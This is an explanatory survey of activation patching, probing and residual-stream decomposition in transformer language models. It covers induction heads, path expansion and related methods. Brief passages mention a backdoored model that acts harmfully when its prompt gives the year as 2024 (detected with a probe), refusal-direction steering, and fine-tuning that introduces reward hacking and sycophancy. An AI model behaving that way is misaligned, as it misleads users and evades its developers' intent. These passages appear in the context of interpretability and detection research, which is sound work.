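# Activation patching and representation editing as tools for diagnosing language models

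## Why researchers intervene on a model's activations

Activation patching and representation editing are techniques for finding which internal states of a language model cause a given behaviour. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible continuation of a text. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In activation patching, a researcher replaces some activations with those from another run and measures how the output changes. In representation editing, the researcher changes them along a chosen direction instead. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

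Much of the subject builds on three papers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) broke down the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, into parts that researchers can intervene on. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, published at ICLR 2024, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how much patching results depend on the experimenter's choice of method. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied control by looking for a direction in a chat model's activations that switches its refusals on and off.

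### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an example Zhang and Nanda use, the model looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. An embedding is a vector that may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output.

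The text then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each containing a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the current position's running sum. This is how the position of "in" can receive information about "Eiffel". The MLP processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that usually widens it, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division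 of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs transform it and often supply facts. Researchers need experiments to test whether this holds for a particular prompt.

An activation is any vector that the model computes at some layer and token position while it processes a text, such as the state of the residual stream or the output of one head. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the model computes its activations again for every text.

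After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give the next-token probabilities. Only the differences between logits therefore affect these probabilities. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Rome", then "Paris" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Rome", whatever the scores of the other tokens. This gap, called the logit difference, is a common measure of an intervention's effect. To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and repeats the whole computation.

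### Base models and fine-tuned models

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A base model continues documents, so when given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since its training text also includes lists of questions. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data or on people's preferences between answers. Developers fine-tune chat models to follow instructions and hold a dialogue, and they wrap each request in a template of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Most also train the model to refuse harmful requests.

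Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture. The same prompt then produces somewhat different activations in many places in the original and fine-tuned models, and researchers cannot tell from the models' answers alone which of those differences caused the new behaviour. This matters because fine-tuning often introduces problems. Barez and colleagues name reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend, and sycophancy, in which it tells users what they would like to hear.

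A model's new behaviour might come from new mechanisms or from existing ones used differently. Arditi and colleagues mention early evidence for the second possibility. In one experiment they cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to be less toxic, then found they could undo the change just by scaling a small number of MLP weights.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The obvious way to study an activation is to check what information it contains with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text. A researcher runs the model over many sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations carry information about parts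 of speech. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and picks the highest-scoring label.

A probe predicts a label from an activation, but training it doesn't test what the model does with that activation. Suppose that at some layer a model computes an activation with two entries, (a, b), that b always equals a, and that the model's output is 2a. An input that makes a equal to 3 gives the activation (3, 3) and the output 6. A probe trained on b alone learns to double it and predicts the model's output perfectly on every input, even though the model computes that output from a. Researchers can discover this by changing one entry at a time and running the rest of the model. Changing only b to 10 leaves the output at 6, while changing only a to 10 makes it 20.

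The probe correctly found the information in b, but the model does not use b. More data would not have helped, because 2a, 2b and a + b are equal on every input the model can receive, so a researcher cannot tell from recorded activations which one the model computes. To find out, the researcher has to create a state in which a and b differ, since the model never produces one by itself.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same point in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network they constructed to add three numbers. Its hidden layer holds three values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. The output copies the sum of all three and gives the other two values a weight of zero. Someone who suspected that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third could read both the intermediate sum and the third input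 from the hidden layer, but would be wrong because the output uses neither.

An intervention exposes the error. Researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the first hidden value with the one the network computes for (4, 5, 6). If the network used the suspected algorithm, the output would now be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6.

These are toy models built to fail, but Geiger and colleagues found much the same pattern in a trained model. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Part of this task is working out how the object phrases of the two sentences relate. Probes detected that relation at nearly all the locations the researchers examined, but swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that affected the model's answer.

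Correlation can also make a probe appear to detect a feature that is absent from the activations. In an experiment on synthetic text, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested activations that lacked the probed feature but contained another. When the two features were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent, the chance level expected for an absent feature. As the correlation rose, so did the accuracy, even though the probed feature was still absent.

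Models may still often use the information that probes find. Belinkov describes two studies that followed probing with an intervention and reached opposite conclusions. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test agreement, so it evidently used the information the probe had found. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property may barely affect the model's performance even when a probe can detect that property easily. This second result doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the information, because a model may hold the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy could change nothing even if the model was using it.

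Some tasks, such as monitoring, can work well knowing only that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues discuss a model trained to behave normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe, fitted without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, scored a randomly chosen triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time. Showing that the information is present doesn't explain why the model misbehaves, so Barez and colleagues treat probes as a source of hypotheses for causal tests.

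### The causal question

Such a test asks: what would the output have been had this internal state been different? Changing the prompt does not answer it. A new prompt changes a and b together, along with nearly everything else in the network. The researcher has to hold the prompt fixed, alter one activation partway through the run, and let the remaining layers compute from there. If h is the activation, h′ its replacement and M some score of the output, such as the logit difference, then

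effect = M(ordinary run) − M(run with h′ in place of h).

Researchers can test directly whether a vector affects a model's output by running the model twice on the same text and changing only that vector. Few sciences allow such a direct test. A doctor, for example, cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, and must compare groups of patients instead. Geiger and colleagues point out that a neural network is a closed system in which an experimenter can observe and manipulate everything, so researchers avoid the usual difficulty of inferring causes when part of the system is hidden.

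Another difficulty is that the researcher has to choose a specific replacement, h′, for the activation h. Activation patching takes h′ from another run, while representation editing makes it from h by adding, removing or swapping a component. The result may not hold for other replacements or prompts. The replacement may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model computes in ordinary use. For example, setting b to 10 in the toy model gave the activation (3, 10), which no input produces. That was harmless because the toy model's output doesn't depend on b, but later layers of a real model might respond to such an activation in ways that reveal little about how the model normally works.

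### A place, a direction, a mechanism

When an intervention changes the output, researchers may want to conclude that a location in the model matters, that a direction controls a behaviour, or that they understand a mechanism. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people often move from one to the next without it.

One reason to intervene is to find a layer, head or token position whose activation affects the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda call this localisation and regard it as a basic goal of the field. In the toy model, replacing the whole activation (3, 3) with (5, 5) from another input moves the output from 6 to 10. This shows that the activation matters, but not which entry caused the change or how. Barez and colleagues add that a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of what produces the behaviour, since transformers often process the same information along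 several routes. Zhang and Nanda also found that different ways of running the experiment identify different components as important, which makes the results less reliable than they look.

Successfully steering a behaviour by adding a vector to a model's activation does not show that the vector's direction is the one the model uses, or that it is the only one that works. In the toy model, subtracting the average activation over inputs where a is 3 from the average over inputs where a is 5 gives the vector (2, 2). Adding this vector to the activation (3, 3) raises the output from 6 to 10, although only its first component affects the output. Adding (2, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 2), has the same effect.

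Research on refusal has found something similar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Arditi and colleagues call their own paper an existence proof and acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger, or might not match any easily named concept.

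Researchers understand a mechanism when they can describe the steps from input to output well enough to predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. In the toy model, the last step doubles the first entry and ignores the second, so it should output 10 for (5, 3) and 6 for (3, 5). For a real network, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three stages of work: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposal. If the proposal fails, researchers must revise either how they divided the network or how they explained the parts.

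The way a model actually performs a task may not resemble anything a person would guess. One small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, and researchers recognised this only in retrospect.

Complete accounts of this kind are scarce. Elhage and colleagues looked for them in models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs. In larger models, researchers usually propose a circuit, a set of components and connections that they think carries out the behaviour, and test whether it is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if the behaviour suffers when they disable it, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when they replace everything outside it with activations from a run on an altered prompt. Barez and colleagues write that small circuits seldom pass both tests, and that a circuit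 typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour either. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not give researchers a reliable way to control the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one is disabled. They also warn that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

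## How a transformer's output splits into separate contributions

A transformer adds together the outputs of its attention heads and MLPs, so researchers can write its logits as a sum and calculate each term's contribution. Elhage and colleagues developed this account on small models without MLPs and ignored layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it in most transformers. The sum is exact for these simplified models but needs some qualifications for the language models people use in practice.

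### The residual stream as a sum

Each attention head or MLP reads from the residual stream by multiplying the current vector by a matrix to get its input, and later writes to the stream by adding its output. Nothing else changes the stream, so its final value is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Unembedding is linear, so multiplying each of these terms by the unembedding matrix and adding the results gives the same logits as unembedding the final value.

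Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. At the last position of "The Eiffel Tower is in", the embedding is (1, 0), a head has written (0, 2) and an MLP has written (1, −1), so the final vector is (2, 1). The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the stream. Subtracting the vector for "Rome" from the vector for "Paris" gives a single vector that reads off the logit difference. If that vector is (1, 2), the contributions are:

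| Component | What it wrote | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

Each number in the last column is a direct contribution, the part of the result that comes from a component's output without passing through any later component. Researchers can calculate it for a single logit, a logit difference or any other direction.

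A component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If the MLP comes after the head, the head's output is part of the MLP's input. Suppose the MLP would have written (0, 0) without the head's output. Removing the head then removes both the head's 4 and the MLP's −1, so the logit difference falls by 3 instead of 4. Later components can also compensate for the removed one, which further reduces the effect.

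Because the head's output is a separate term, a researcher can subtract it from the stream and add a different vector without changing what the other components have already added. If the same head outputs (0, −1) on a prompt about the Colosseum, swapping in that vector changes the sum from (2, 1) to (2, −2) and the logit difference from 4 to −2, provided the MLP's output stays the same. Activation patching makes the same kind of swap in real models, but there the later components recompute their outputs.

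The same arithmetic shows why researchers study directions in the stream rather than its individual coordinates. Rotating every vector in the example by 90 degrees anticlockwise turns the embedding into (0, 1), the head's output into (−2, 0), the MLP's output into (1, 1) and the reading vector into (−2, 1). The contributions are still 1, 4 and −1, although the embedding's first coordinate has changed from 1 to 0. Rotating a whole model's stream in this way, by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes any single coordinate more likely to stand for something than a direction that mixes many coordinates. Rotating the neurons inside an MLP, however, would change its output, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function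 to each neuron separately.

### Connections between distant layers

Because layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, researchers can also describe how one layer feeds another, even when many layers lie between them. If an early layer writes to the stream through an output matrix W_O and a later one reads from it through an input matrix W_I, the product W_I W_O describes their direct connection. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights because the model behaves as if it had these weights but doesn't store them.

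In the two-dimensional example, a head that writes only along (0, 1) has no direct connection to a neuron that reads with the weights (3, 0), because the dot product of these two vectors is zero. In a large model, two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that don't overlap, because each head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the stream has.

Information stays in the residual stream until a component writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may remove the information they read. This would help free up space in a crowded stream. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. The model must therefore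 represent many signals in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because of this, Elhage and colleagues preferred to trace connections through virtual weights rather than interpret the stream's contents directly.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

In the usual description of attention, a layer concatenates the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives the same output. Each head in a layer is therefore an independent term in the sum, like the single head in the example.

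Each head computes a value vector W_V x_j from the stream x_j at every position j so far. At the current position i, it averages these vectors using its attention weights A_ij, then multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O. Since all of this is linear once the attention weights are known, the two matrices combine into one, W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's output at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

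The head calculates its attention weights separately, by scoring each pair of positions as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j and applying a softmax to the scores. Here W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. So W_QK determines which positions the head takes information from, and W_OV determines what information it takes and how that changes the residual stream.

The head in the Eiffel Tower example might have written (0, 2) because it gave "Eiffel" an attention weight of 0.8, W_OV turned that token's vector into (0, 2.5), and the other tokens added nothing. Its contribution of 4 is then 0.8 × 5. The head would have contributed 2 if it had attended to "Eiffel" half as much, or if its attention had stayed the same but W_OV had produced (0, 1.25). A researcher comparing two prompts or two versions of a model can't tell from the contribution alone which of these changed, and so has to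 check the attention weights and the values separately.

### Path expansion in a one-layer model

These pieces are enough to write out all the logits of a small model. Let t be the text, with each token represented by a vector that has a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A model with no layers embeds each token and then unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E t. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, for example by making "Obama" likely after "Barack".

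Adding one layer of attention heads gives a product of three factors, which act on t from right to left:

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E) · t.

T(t) is the logits at every position, h runs over the heads, and A^h is head h's matrix of attention weights. In each product with ⊗, the matrix on the left mixes information between positions, and the matrix on the right transforms the vector at each position. Id is the identity matrix, so on the left of ⊗ it keeps information at its own position. The Id inside the second factor represents the residual stream passing through the layer unchanged, and the heads add their outputs to that stream.

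Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum:

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)) · t.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term is a route from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which is the only path in a model with no layers. Each other term goes through one attention head.

Each head's term contains two tables with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, gives the score with which one token attends to another. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, gives the effect of attending to a token on every logit. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a next token whose probability the head changes.

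With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to understand. Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, raising the probability of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues measured this with the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this measure. The measure is imperfect because a head's matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if the head lowers the logits of some tokens it attends to.

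The tables also revealed an error that would be hard to explain from the model's outputs. If a single head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit relates "keep" only to the current word, and the OV circuit relates "keep" only to the next word, so the head cannot make the next word depend on the current one.

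### Two layers and induction heads

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already contains the outputs of the first-layer heads. It can use them in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition, after the query, key and value. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves.

The logits of a two-layer model expand in the same way as before, with one new kind of term. When a first-layer head h₁ moves information to a position and a second-layer head h₂ moves it on, the pair contributes

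(A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E).

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern and OV circuit. With 12 heads in each layer, the sum has 144 terms for pairs, 24 for individual heads and one for the direct path. Q- and K-composition add no terms to it, because they affect the logits through the attention weights A^h₂. To study them, researchers have to expand each of the second layer's attention scores into parts that depend on what the first layer wrote on the query side, the key side, both or neither.

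The key-side part turned out to be the important one. It produces induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model later reaches another "D". An induction head raises the probability of "urs" in two steps:

1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "urs", it therefore adds information to the stream that the previous token was "D".
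2. At the second "D", a second-layer head compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. The key at the first "urs" now carries the information about "D", so the two match. The head attends to "urs" and copies it to the output.

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. A one-layer model can't do this, because its keys depend only on the token at their own position. It can learn that "D" often leads to "urs" when "urs" has appeared before, but it must learn this separately for every pair of tokens. An induction head works even for tokens that never normally occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy.

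The researchers also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the key-side part of its QK circuit should match identical tokens. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head they did. The researchers first noticed these heads by their strong K-composition, but heads with strong K-composition can also have negative eigenvalues, so the check provides some independent evidence.

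Elhage and colleagues reported that large language models also contain many induction heads. Later work suggests that some of them copy meanings instead of exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which models need to copy nonsense strings, from concept induction heads, which are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

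### How much each kind of path contributes

The expansion lists every path but doesn't show which ones matter. To find out, Elhage and colleagues ran the two-layer model several times on the same text, reusing activations from earlier runs:

1. They ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed. They saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream in its place, leaving only the direct path.
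3. In a third run, again with fixed patterns, they gave each head the output saved in the second run. Those outputs came from the embeddings alone, so this run contained the direct path and the individual heads but no virtual heads.

Each further run adds paths that pass through one more head, and the resulting change in the model's loss (its prediction error) measures how much those paths contribute. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from individual heads, while virtual heads made little difference. Second-layer heads mattered more than first-layer ones.

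This result covers only V-composition. The attention patterns stayed fixed, so the second-layer heads kept attending to the right places even when the first-layer heads wrote nothing. The first layer could therefore look unimportant in this measurement while still being essential to induction. Elhage and colleagues also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

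They also later corrected the paper's diagram of the connections between heads, in which a single previous-token head in the first layer fed all the induction heads through K-composition and no other composition was significant. Because of a bug in the underlying library, the diagram showed something narrower than the strength of each connection. The corrected version still shows the strong link from the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic account of induction holds, but the model's circuit is more complex than the paper first claimed.

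### Attention patterns and layer normalisation

The logits are a linear function of the tokens only while the attention patterns are fixed. In a single run the patterns are fixed, so the contributions add up exactly. But the contributions can mispredict the result of an intervention, because changing an early activation changes the queries and keys that later heads compute, and so changes where those heads attend. In the induction example, removing the first-layer head's output would leave the second-layer head with nothing to match, even though the first head may have contributed almost nothing directly to the logit of "urs".

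Layer normalisation causes a similar difficulty. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices, but the divisor depends on the whole vector. If the final normalisation divided the stream in the Eiffel Tower example by 2, the contributions would become 0.5, 2 and −0.5, which still add up to the new logit difference of 2. Removing the head would also change the divisor, and therefore the contributions of the embedding and the MLP. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) keeps the divisor at its value in the original run, so the contributions add up but again describe only that run.

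### Extending the account to MLPs

MLPs are the largest omission, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues could apply path expansion before and after an MLP's nonlinear function, but not through it, because that function doesn't split in the same way. The input to each neuron is a linear function of the residual stream, so it splits into contributions from the embedding and from each head. In the last layer, the neuron's effect on the logits is also linear.

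Suppose two heads each contribute 1 to a neuron that adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive or 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1. Removing either head alone would reduce the output to 0, so each head seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2.

One way round this is to use a simpler nonlinearity. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) discusses bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, which researchers can break down into eigenvectors. Some contributions belong to pairs of components. For example, in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², the middle term depends on both a and b. Few language models use bilinear layers, so the paper explores ways to convert ordinary MLPs into polynomials after training.

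Chen and colleagues instead treat MLPs the way Elhage and colleagues treated attention. A head takes a weighted sum of value vectors from different positions, and an MLP takes a weighted sum of the output vectors of its neurons. In both cases the nonlinear function only sets the weights. If researchers hold those weights at their values for a particular prompt, the whole model becomes linear for that prompt. The method, UNPACK, starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit and divides it among the positions or neurons that supplied it. It then divides those shares among the earlier components that produced them, and repeats until it reaches the input tokens.

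Chen and colleagues checked UNPACK's scores against the effects of interventions. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they scored how strongly each component fed later ones, then cut those connections and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, the scores and the drop in performance had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.96. They also tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". Wang and colleagues had identified a 26-head circuit for this task with path patching, a form of activation patching that alters a single connection. For three connections in that circuit, UNPACK found the expected type of earlier head in at least 95 per cent of cases, usually ranking it in the top three.

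The method also assigned large contributions to first-layer components on every prompt, whether or not the prompt involved the task. Chen and colleagues could recognise these only by comparing the results with those from matched prompts from which they had removed the task. On the matched prompts, first-layer components appeared almost as often, while known circuit components in the layers soon after them appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. A large contribution may come from something the model adds to every output, and a researcher who examines just one prompt could mistake it for part of the mechanism.

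UNPACK also has to divide the credit for a head's output among its query, key and value, and it gives each a third. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other splits, but the equal split is still a convention. For example, if an attention weight of 0.8 is multiplied by a value of 5 to give a contribution of 4, nothing in the model determines how much of the 4 is due to each.

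In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for connections that hold across all prompts. They trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and no layer normalisation, then replaced the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder is a wider network trained to give the same outputs with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. They could then write the whole model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, plus an error term for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. This expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

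One example shows how contributions combine. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", although no path scores "E" highest. The direct path contributes most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total. A researcher who looked only at the top token on each path would miss the correct answer.

The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to superposition, in which the model fits so many connections into a 256-dimensional stream that some tokens become linked by accident. Other paths usually outweigh this one, so it rarely affects the output, but it makes the prediction worse when it does. Elsewhere in the model, the largest weights were useful. For example, those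 of a feature for Chinese text led to the tokens that make up Chinese characters.

Turner and colleagues therefore had to estimate how each weight affects the model's predictions instead of relying on its size. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, on a test loss of 3.38. That still left around 100 million weights to interpret in a single-layer model.

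## How activation patching works

Activation patching swaps an activation and recomputes everything after it, so it measures the full effect of the change, including how later components respond. A component's direct contribution leaves out those responses and can therefore mispredict the effect of changing the component. The method draws on causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to trace how a treatment produces its effect, and on tests of whether a neural network follows a proposed algorithm.

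### Mediation analysis and interchange interventions

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a language model's neurons and attention heads as mediators between its input and its output.

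In one example, the model was given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigned "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change bypasses a neuron, a researcher uses the "man" prompt but holds the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. To measure how much passes through the neuron, the researcher keeps the "nurse" prompt but gives the neuron its value from the "man" prompt. Activation patching means keeping the prompt and swapping an internal value in this way.

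Vig and colleagues also patched attention weights in GPT-2 small, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Patching 10 heads had as much effect on the model's gender bias as patching all 144, partly because many of the other heads counteracted it. The heads affected gender bias largely independently of each other. Across the models and datasets tested, the effect of patching every head at once differed from the sum of the individual effects by at most 11.3 per cent.

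Geiger and colleagues make the same kind of swap, which they call an interchange intervention, but they start from a hypothesis about what the activation represents. In their addition example, the hypothesis predicts an output of exactly 12 after the swap. The hypothesis passes only if the network gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs. This is stricter than checking whether the output changes, since an activation can have a large effect without representing what the researcher supposed. The later paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory to variables spread across many neurons. Researchers can test for such a variable by swapping only a subspace of an activation.

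### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda describe the standard procedure with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in":

1. In the clean run, researchers give the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, they give it the Colosseum prompt and record the output. The model answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, they give it the Colosseum prompt again but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything that depends on that activation recomputes.

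If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. A common way to score the three runs is by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", although the choice of score and of corruption can change the result. Researchers then normalise the effect:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

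If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the normalised effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of −2 would give −0.25, meaning the clean activation pushed the model further towards "Rome". If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny shift produces a large score.

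Each patched run tests one activation, so researchers do a separate run for every activation of interest and average the results over many pairs of prompts. Testing each attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair. The token positions in the two prompts also have to line up, so Zhang and Nanda replace the key tokens with the same number of other tokens.

Activation patching detects only what differs between the prompts. A component that represents the fact that the answer should be a place does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its activation changes nothing, even if the model cannot answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that researchers can use this to choose what they trace. For example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version finds the activations that track the language of the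 prompt, but not those that track the landmark.

### Denoising and noising

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. The reverse, noising, means patching corrupted activations into the clean run and checking whether the model loses the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can find different components.

Suppose components A and B both feed a component C, which produces the answer. If A and B are redundant, C works as long as either of them is clean. Noising A alone then has no effect, because B is still clean, but denoising A alone in the corrupted run restores the behaviour.

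If C requires both A and B, the results are reversed. Noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. A researcher who only denoised one component at a time would miss both A and B in this case, and one who only noised one at a time would miss them when either one is enough.

If a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, that is weak evidence that the patched component is irrelevant. The output may depend on two components together, and the patched one might hold half of the information the model needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that does not follow when both components are needed.

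Both arrangements occur in real transformers. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records the previous token, so the model needs both heads. Backup heads provide redundancy by taking over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job. They usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so noising would reveal only the other 30 per cent.

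### What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean

Researchers call an activation sufficient if denoising it (giving it its clean value) restores the behaviour while everything that doesn't depend on it stays corrupted. They call it necessary if noising it (giving it its corrupted value) breaks the behaviour while everything that doesn't depend on it stays clean. Both words have a narrower meaning here than usual, and neither property implies the other. In the redundant case, A is sufficient but not necessary. When C requires both components, A is necessary but not sufficient.

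A component that is sufficient to restore an answer can still depend on many others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation was computed from the clean head output and clean embeddings. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", because the neuron also needs the embedding of "Peace".

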